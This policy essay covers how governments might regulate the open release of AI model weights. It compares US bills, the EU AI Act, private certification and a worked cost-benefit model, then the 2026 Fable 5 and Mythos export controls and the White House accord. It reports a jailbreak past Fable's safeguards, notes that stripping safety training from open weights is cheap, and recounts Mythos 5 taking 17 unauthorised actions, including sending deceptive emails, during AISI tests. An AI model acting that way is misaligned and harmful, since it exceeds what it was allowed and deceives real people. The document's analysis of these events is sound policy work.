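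Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Her National AI Charter Act, which is so far a framework and not a bill, would require them to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need it from a new authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

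This is the only American proposal here that would directly change who holds the compute as well as the models. Google, which has both, would presumably have to split. Separating the two would weaken the advantage that Widder and colleagues saw in owning the infrastructure. But the framework doesn't define an "AI company", and giving Congress the power of approval would expose each decision to lobbying.

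### Prospects in the new Congress

The November elections made legislation more likely, though still not easy to pass. Lau and colleagues count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. The old Congress's unfinished bills will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

President Trump is the main obstacle. In September he suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, Reuters reported. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override.

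Some Republicans are interested. Celeste Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But the revised FRONTIER Act has lost its formal Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least for now. The July version, which he introduced with Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. That helps win over Democrats who want a federal minimum, but it removes a benefit that might have led industry to accept regulation.

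Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI in the Senate, while some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel there. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects a push for frontier-model safety but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. The most likely early law is therefore a narrow one on testing and incident reports. A law requiring a licence to publish weights would be harder to pass, since Nvidia, Microsoft and most of the other signatories of the July letter would have reason to oppose it.

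In the meantime, the White House's new "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the underlying agreement with the companies as voluntary.

### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and lets the European Commission intervene if they fail to meet them, but it doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

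A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not "free and open-source" if it limits use to research, imposes conditions once a product has many users, or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign such an agreement, so K3 would probably not qualify.

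A model loses all this relief if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, so it can include efficiently trained models such as Kimi K2.5.

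The developer of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The Commission can demand information, run its own tests on the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

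Recalls are less effective for open weights because they can't reach copies people have already downloaded. The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider, with their own duties, only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it will usually have no duties under this part of the Act, and the original developer has to anticipate the change.

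### Private certification

In 2025, before he joined the White House and then OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed an alternative that would let private bodies do most of the regulator's work.

1. A legislature authorises a public commission to license private certifiers.
2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits developers that choose to join.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its model.
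4. The developer loses that protection if it acts recklessly or dishonestly, or if the certifier withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission reviews the certifiers and can close one that overlooks violations.

Private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature and pay higher salaries than a government agency can. Joining would be voluntary, so developers wouldn't need permission to publish. Protection from misuse claims would be especially valuable to open developers, who can't supervise their users. This protection would also address Brooks's complaint that liability law pushes these developers to keep their weights private.

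Developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Bullock criticises Anthropic's draft for this reason. It would let evaluators certify themselves, and he expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Ball's licensed certifiers would have more to lose, but only if the public commission knew enough to recognise a bad audit. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act combined the two approaches. CAISI would have licensed private auditors, and developers would have had to accept them or face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

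The promised protection from liability is also hard to justify for the largest harms. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that holding developers liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would give their other duties consequences. Under Ball's scheme, victims of an attack might be unable to sue a certified developer even if the certifier's standards turned out to be wrong. A narrower exemption that excluded mass-casualty harm would keep much of the benefit for open developers while preserving their incentive to be careful.

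### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American firm has trained a near-frontier model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. It earns $300 million a year from AI and spends $700 million a year on AI research. An outside evaluator finds that the model is safe as delivered but substantially helps a person trying to make a biological weapon once someone removes its safeguards.

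Under the **MONITOR Act**, the firm has to apply to the regulator and can't publish until it approves, assuming that the Act's definition of an advanced model covers this one and that publishing weights counts as release. If the regulator considers only the model as delivered, it approves the release, and someone can remove the safeguards within days. If it considers altered versions, it refuses. The firm could then apply to offer a hosted version, or retrain the model without the dangerous material and apply again.

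Under Anthropic's draft, the firm isn't covered if the final bill keeps the June framework's thresholds, because it earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion on research, so it can publish. If it spent $1.1 billion on research, it would be covered, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a judge that the danger is foreseeable and imminent and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The firm could argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack. Unless the department got a temporary order quickly, the weights could be public before the judge ruled.

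**The EU AI Act.** The firm wants European users, so it has to comply. The model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, and the firm should have notified the Commission before or during training. At that scale, the Act's exemptions for open models don't apply. The firm doesn't need approval to release the model, but it must assess and reduce the risk, and publishing a model that it knows can help make a biological weapon would be hard to reconcile with that duty. If it does publish, the Commission can order a withdrawal and impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Assuming that AI is the firm's only business, 3% of its turnover would be about $9 million, so the limit would be €15 million. A fine of that size would hurt the firm but would be small compared with the cost of training the model.

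The evaluator's finding is the same in all three cases, but only prior approval reliably stops the release, and only if the regulator considers altered versions of the model. The EU's approach depends on whether the firm obeys, and Anthropic's depends on how quickly the department acts. If the evaluator had found no serious danger, prior approval would rank last. The firm would have had to wait for permission under the MONITOR Act, while under Anthropic's draft it could have published as soon as it finished the required tests and reports.

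### What the regulator could afford

CAISI, which would have a central role in several of these proposals, has a budget of about $15 million a year, or roughly $3 million for each of the five or so frontier developers. A developer that meets Anthropic's research-spending test spends more than 65 times CAISI's entire budget on research alone.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside those companies. If an evaluator cost $300,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 50, or ten per company, with nothing left for computing. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators for a year would cost about $2.2 million, assuming $4 an hour per accelerator, and a thorough test also requires retraining the model as an attacker would.

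Private evaluators could do some of the work. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and clearances matter most for biological and cyber weapons. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell would use both government and independent testers. Fees could pay for a larger staff. The US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its costs from the companies it oversees, and Jayapal's charter authority would do something similar.

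A shortage of staff would have opposite effects under different laws. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, which bars release before approval, applications would pile up and permissible models would stay unpublished. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could deploy its model if the government missed its deadline, so a slow agency would let every model through. If the weights were published, any mistake could not be undone. Congress could limit both problems by letting a developer offer its model on its own servers if the regulator missed the deadline, since the developer could still withdraw it. The developer would have to wait for a decision before publishing the weights.

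## Whether control must be settled before open release is regulated

Some critics of restricting open release argue that governments must decide who should hold the most capable models before deciding whether anyone may publish them.

They argue that a rule against publishing leaves the capability with particular people, and that whether everyone else is safer depends on who those people are and what they are likely to do. In their view, anyone who supports the rule has therefore already assumed something about whom to trust.

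*The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, a post on the IESE business school's blog, says the case against openness implies that only certain people and companies deserve trust. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on alternatives to open release, told the Carnegie Council that open release is "a high-stakes control question", with dangers both in leaving models to a few large companies and in letting malicious people have them. Konwinski writes that who gets access and who gets to decide is "what is actually being debated, whether we acknowledge it or not". His example is from mid-2026, when researchers criticised Anthropic for a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

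The claim that control comes first can mean that nobody can justify a release rule without saying who should hold the models, or that nobody can enforce such a rule without controlling the compute. The first claim is logical and the second is practical, and either could be true without the other.

### Whether a rule can be justified without an answer

The logical claim is right that trust in the developer matters. Suppose two countries each have one developer with the same dangerous model. In the first, courts, journalists and a legislature watch the developer closely. In the second, the developer answers only to the security ministry. A ban on publishing the model's weights could be sensible in the first country and disastrous in the second.

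Governments can regulate open release before they settle who should control frontier models. A court can freeze a disputed estate before deciding who inherits, so long as it is fairly confident that the executor won't empty the accounts in the meantime. A legislature can likewise restrict a release without knowing who the ideal holder is, if it thinks publishing the model would be more dangerous than leaving it with its current holder.

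If governments had to settle who should control frontier AI before choosing a policy, they would have no basis for permitting open release either. A government that lets anyone publish a model is trusting developers to judge what is safe, and it is also trusting every later user. Moonshot made a decision on everybody's behalf when it published Kimi K3, which is what Konwinski criticizes Anthropic for doing.

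The benefit of a publishing ban to closed developers is also easy to exaggerate. Anthropic would have had Fable 5 whether or not Moonshot published K3. A ban on K3 would have taken an alternative away from Anthropic's customers, and it should be judged by how much more likely that makes abuse, which isn't obvious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that open release will increase competition among companies that build on models, but describes its effect on competition among model developers as uncertain.

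Publishing weights can even strengthen those who are already powerful. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks without internet access, with no usage policy to negotiate. This protects an agency from being cut off by a supplier, but it also removes a company that might have refused to help with something it thought wrong. So even someone who cares mainly about concentrated power has to consider the particular model and who would use it. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the benefits of open weights, but say these benefits don't determine whether a developer should release any specific model.

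### Whether a rule can be enforced without controlling compute

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that if governments restrict open models and offer no supervised alternative, people will get the capability in ways that are harder to see, such as through smuggled chips, foreign cloud companies, or small models on their own machines. Subsidised access to monitored cloud computing would keep more of this activity visible, though people determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. Gomes would rather let weights circulate and build the controls into the chips.

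Under that plan, chips would keep a signed record of every large training run. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, so nobody could secretly copy them. Chips would also have to check in with an authority from time to time, and would lose some capability if they didn't.

But a frontier model that runs only on approved installations isn't open in the usual sense. Somebody has to approve the installations, so the plan shifts the question of trust from releasing weights to licensing chips. Chips without the mechanism would also stay in use for years. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which gradually phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and argues that governing new production is enough to start with. That is reasonable for training future models, but people could still use the old chips to run any model published during the transition.

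Whether the practical claim holds depends partly on whom a government wants to stop. A government doesn't need to control compute to bar a developer in its own territory from publishing a model, because it knows where the company is and can fine it. Control of compute matters more when the developer is abroad or people already have copies. Even then, a government has other tools. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation that crosses into theft of intellectual property.

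Tech Policy Press argues that a ban doesn't need perfect enforcement, and points to countries that have improved public safety by banning guns. The comparison is only partly apt, because a smuggled gun arms one person, while a published model can supply everyone who wants it. A ban that stops nine developers out of ten may therefore prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm. This is a good reason to doubt a weak ban, but a government can still start by regulating the companies it can reach before it controls the world's chips.

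### Acting while the question is open

The most direct argument for regulating open release before settling who should control frontier AI is that a mistaken restriction is easier to correct than a mistaken release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes open release as irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a ban. A government that is unsure about control could therefore restrict a release temporarily and let the developer publish later if its concerns prove unfounded.

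Howard replies that regulation may also be impossible to undo, because it creates a group of people with superior technology and strong reasons to defend their position. Like the advocates of a pause, he wants to keep options open, but he thinks restriction removes them. He is probably right about a ban with no end date. A ban that lapses after 90 days unless the legislature renews it gives the developer much less time to become entrenched. The public would still have to trust the developer with a model it already has, but for three months rather than permanently. A long temporary ban may achieve little anyway, since another developer could publish an equivalent model within months.

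People who disagree about trust might also agree on a test of what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear rogue users, say it would be irresponsible to release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp. Yet in *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, he would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that publication would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce that danger instead of shifting access to another country. Amodei's proposal to test first also relies on this kind of agreement.

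Even with a shared test, someone who distrusts the people who would keep control of a failed model will want stronger evidence before failing it. Buytaert calls for "extraordinary evidence", while Hendrycks and colleagues would require independent evaluation of models merely suspected of dangerous abilities. Their disagreement about trust will probably lead them to disagree about the threshold for failing a model.

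Finally, most open models are too weak to raise the question of who should control them. A model that translates menus, for example, gives no one power over others, so governments can leave it alone without first deciding who should control AI. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm much easier.

He also thought that such a model was only a matter of time, and the margin may be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Such scores show that weakness is a poor reason for ignoring the strongest open models, though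 they don't show that a novice could make a weapon.

### A worked example

A simple model shows when the disagreement about trust changes the decision. The numbers are an illustration, and none of them is an estimate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Benefit lost by holding the model back | 10 |
| H | Harm from a catastrophe that the published model makes possible | 10,000 |
| p | Chance of that catastrophe after release | 1% |
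| q | Share of the expected harm that a fully effective restriction averts | 0.5 |
| A | Harm if the remaining holders abuse their position | 1,000 |
| r | Amount by which the restriction raises the chance of that abuse | 1% |
| e | Fraction of the restriction that takes effect | 0.8 |

Holding the model back is worthwhile when

e(qpH − rA) > c

The expected harm from release, pH, is 100. A fully effective restriction averts half of that harm, or 50, but adds an expected 10 in harm from abuse by the holders, for a net gain of 40. If 80% of the restriction takes effect, the gain is 32. That is more than the lost benefit of 10, so the government should hold the model back.

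If only 20% of the restriction takes effect, the gain falls to 8 and release is better. The break-even point is 25%. If instead r is 5%, the expected abuse is 50, which cancels the harm averted, so the rule is not justified at any level of enforcement. If r is above 5%, stricter enforcement makes the outcome worse.

At 80% enforcement, the restriction is worthwhile as long as r is below 3.75%. People who trust the holders to different degrees, and so put r at 0.5% or at 3%, can therefore support the same rule. They only need to agree that r is below 3.75%.

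Suppose, in the same example, that reasonable people put r anywhere from 0 to 5% and the other numbers stay the same. They would all release a model with p below 0.25%, because restricting it would do more harm than good even if they trusted the holders completely. They would all hold back a model with p above 1.25%, because releasing it would do more harm than restricting it even on the most pessimistic view of the holders. The decision depends on how much they trust the holders only when p is between those limits. A capability test can therefore attract wide support for extreme cases and still cause arguments about borderline ones.

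Three of the quantities are in serious dispute. Advocates of restriction think pH is large, defenders of openness think r is large, and people such as Krikorian and Gomes think e is small. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* offers some evidence about p. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. But that increase concerns AI in general, and publishing a single model would account for only part of it.

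### What the example leaves out

The example treats the decision as final. Suppose the regulator thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, with r at 1% and enforcement at 80%. Compared with releasing the model now, holding it back permanently gains 22 if p is 1% and loses 14 if p is 0.1%, an average gain of 4. Now suppose the regulator can learn p in a tenth of the time over which these gains and losses accumulate. It can hold the model back until then and release it if p turns out to be 0.1%, which limits the loss to 1.4 and raises the average gain to 10.3. The higher average favors a temporary restriction, provided the regulator actually lifts it when the evidence is reassuring.

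The example also counts the full loss c however poorly the restriction works. That suits a ban that legitimate businesses obey and attackers ignore. But if a failed ban let everyone use a foreign copy, businesses would recover the lost benefit too. Then e would multiply c as well as the other terms, so poor enforcement would make the rule matter less but wouldn't change whether it was justified.

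Withholding a model delays some people more than others. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) assumes that when a developer withholds a model, attackers and defenders both look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign release. In the paper's illustrative baseline, a well-resourced attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find one, and an ordinary defender about 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and the defender 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore adds more to the defender's expected capability than to the attacker's. It adds the most to casual attackers, who would have had little chance of finding a substitute.

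Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards that users can remove | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or gated | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, keeping the model hosted ranks first in 32.3% of cases, nearly the same share as publishing it with safeguards. The table is more useful as evidence that choosing only between release and restriction leaves out good options. Early access for defenders ranks first in Commey's baseline, only narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards.

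Commey's baseline also sets the one-time losses from a controlled system at zero. These losses include the political capture of whoever runs the system, so the baseline in effect assumes that the holder won't be captured. When Commey varies the figure, hosted access is best in 25.8% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range and 12.7% in the highest. So even a much more elaborate model depends on someone's estimate of how far the holder can be trusted, as the logical version of the priority claim implies.

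The choice also depends on other defences. In Frazier, Brooks and Patja (2025), *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI*, Brooks questions the assumption that limiting access to models is the main or only effective protection against catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts expected the risk to fall close to its baseline if developers kept frontier weights closed and guarded against attempts to bypass safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. If screening accounted for most of this reduction, q would be small and the case for restricting release would be weaker.

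The example also leaves out races between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that publish all their findings about capabilities at once, and finds that this ends the contest to arrive first, much as the regulated-source proposal was meant to do. Published weights reveal much less than a laboratory's full findings, so open release would probably do less to slow a race. It could even speed one up if closed developers felt they had to stay ahead.

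### Compute and release together

A rule on releasing weights governs only one part of an AI system. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that different parties control the compute, the data, the weights and the skilled staff, and that the law can open one of these while leaving another closed. Compute and weights can each be open or closed, which gives four combinations.

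| | Release restricted | Release free |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute concentrated** | Haydn Belfield's plan for one international training facility, with its models under supervision | Kimi K3, which anyone can download but which needs data-centre equipment to run |
| **Compute dispersed** | Meta's first LLaMA, whose weights went to approved researchers | Howard's suggestion that gamers pool their graphics cards to train open models |

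Restricted release with dispersed compute is the least stable combination. Any approved holder can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA, and people with their own chips can run a leaked copy without going through a cloud company.

Concentrated compute with free release can last longer, but it could end if the few companies that can afford frontier training stop publishing, as Meta has suggested it might, or if smaller models become good enough that people no longer need a data centre. Konwinski wants to prevent dependence on those few companies by creating a research commons with frontier-scale compute, funded by public and philanthropic money. He accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories, so it would spread control of research more than control of the frontier.

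An arrangement that restricts both compute and release lasts only while every major owner of compute cooperates. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. China's share is enough to break an American restriction, as Moonshot showed by publishing K3. Within one country, though, the arrangement may be too stable, because those who hold the models can use each one to extend their lead over everyone else.

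Dispersing compute and releasing models freely is hard to reverse, because nobody can recall the models or track all the chips. But the cost of training makes this arrangement harder to achieve at the frontier, where volunteers would probably depend on a richer developer to publish a model.

A government that wants a restriction to last therefore has a reason to keep compute in few hands, but this also makes those who control it more dangerous. In the worked example, suppose that concentrating compute raises enforcement from 50% to 80% but also raises r from 1% to 4%. The gain from holding the model back then falls from 20 to 8, which is less than the lost benefit of 10, so the restriction is no longer worth having.

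## Whether the gatekeepers can be trusted

In that example, r is the added chance that the remaining holders abuse their position. Its size depends on who they are and who oversees them. Until recently, anyone estimating r had little evidence beyond a general view of governments and companies. In 2026 the US government took one company's best models off the market and delayed another's, and three laboratories disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

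### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a review system for new models.

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
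2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on would be covered.
3. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part in the review voluntarily. The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves their existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced into the review couldn't sue under it.

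In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects early review to help officials find vulnerabilities sooner. It also warns that review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or 30 days is too short. Federal systems holding sensitive details about frontier models would also attract attackers.

The same analysts describe a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore decides which models are dangerous enough to review, while belonging to a group of agencies that wants to use them. This gives the reviewer an interest in the result, though the arrangement isn't improper, since intelligence agencies probably understand hacking tools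 better than anyone else in government.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5, a stronger cybersecurity model, and has safeguards meant to block most requests for help with hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls in this way.

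The order applied to foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users and left its older ones running.

Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found one that reached the Mythos capabilities underneath Fable. It also mentions a concern, supported only by anonymous sources, that a China-linked group might exploit the flaw.

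Anthropic disputed the danger the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It conceded that no developer can yet make a model resist every jailbreak, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

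Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish the evidence outsiders needed to check. Still, an independent tester could confirm or refute the company's claim about other models, while the government's stated concern was too vague to test.

The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted cyber-defence partners. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is a much broader aim than closing a security hole.

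By then OpenAI had also delayed a release. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing it generally as planned. The company said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news" for users. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the company agreed to let the government approve every customer. Even by OpenAI's account, the launch closely resembled the staged release that the June order describes, and it came about five weeks before the deadline for designing the framework.

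### The framework and the accord

Officials presented that framework to the leading developers at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. The public also doesn't know who the trusted partners are.

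Leaving open-weight models out of the review spares their developers a delay. But some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Officials from several agencies conduct the review in high-security environments with detailed access logs. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model.

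On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised to monitor their models, maintain an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review compliance. The companies also promised to try to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the promises morally binding, but no law requires the companies to keep them.

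Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's head of personnel. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) adds that Clayton has no background in technology, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang advises the president on AI. Nvidia sells the chips that every proposal to restrict compute would affect.

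The force has until about the start of February to report on risks and on the government's role. Under its charter, it will review how companies report hacks and other incidents and recommend improvements under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton's statements have since been tougher than the accord. In October he said a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, and that the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

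CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" for its board committee to have met by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are any minimum internal standards to audit against.

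The accord may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A victim of a future incident might then argue in court that a developer without an outside auditor had been careless.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the president now decides, without any law from Congress, what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Its main concern is favouritism. An administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model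 while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

The centre doesn't claim that either abuse has happened. It expects them because of the administration's record, including its dispute with Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Four months after the dispute began, another department took Anthropic's best models offline.

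Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes the same criticism from the right. He told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Joe Biden's policy, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both the centre and Thierer complain that nobody outside can see the rules, though the centre fears that a president will play favourites and Thierer objects to the burden on companies.

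"Licensing" describes the treatment of GPT-5.6 quite well. OpenAI was ready to launch but waited, at officials' request, until they were satisfied. It could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The treatment of Fable 5 was closer to a product recall, since Anthropic had released the model without needing permission and the government acted afterwards.

The Center for American Progress goes further, saying that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. The Fable case is weak evidence for this. Anthropic says it worked with both the US government and Britain's AISI in the weeks before launch to attack the model's safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic didn't lose its model for refusing a review. A developer could find that more worrying, because cooperating before a launch would then offer little protection afterwards.

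The best defence of the government is that it faced a plausible danger with few legal tools. Only Fable's safeguards separated the public from Mythos 5, and officials had reason to think someone had got past them. Waiting would have given any attackers more time, while a mistaken shutdown could be reversed, and Anthropic did switch the model back on after less than three weeks. Congress had passed no law for such cases, so officials used the one available, and they let vetted defenders regain access first. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

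Later tests made the concern about Mythos look more reasonable. For cybersecurity evaluations in July, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off important safeguards. Nolan reports that the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Someone who had fully bypassed Fable's safeguards might have been able to produce similar behaviour. But the tests don't show that the June jailbreak went nearly that far.

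The secrecy is partly justified. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to appear weaker on it, and attackers would learn what officials considered most dangerous.

But this defence justifies the government's power to act quickly better than it justifies how the government used that power. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so a ban on foreign nationals did not fit the stated problem. The ban addressed the problem only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The need to hide test questions also doesn't explain why the government withheld the definition of a covered model.

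The summer's events are therefore evidence that officials have wide discretion and explain little, but not that they used that discretion for personal or party advantage. Secrecy would make such use hard to find, though. Anyone estimating r should probably raise it somewhat because of the missing safeguards, without treating the hypothetical abuses as if they had occurred.

### Whether users moved to open models

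Some customers reacted by looking for models that nobody could take away. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Another executive said that hardly any company now buys from only one AI developer.

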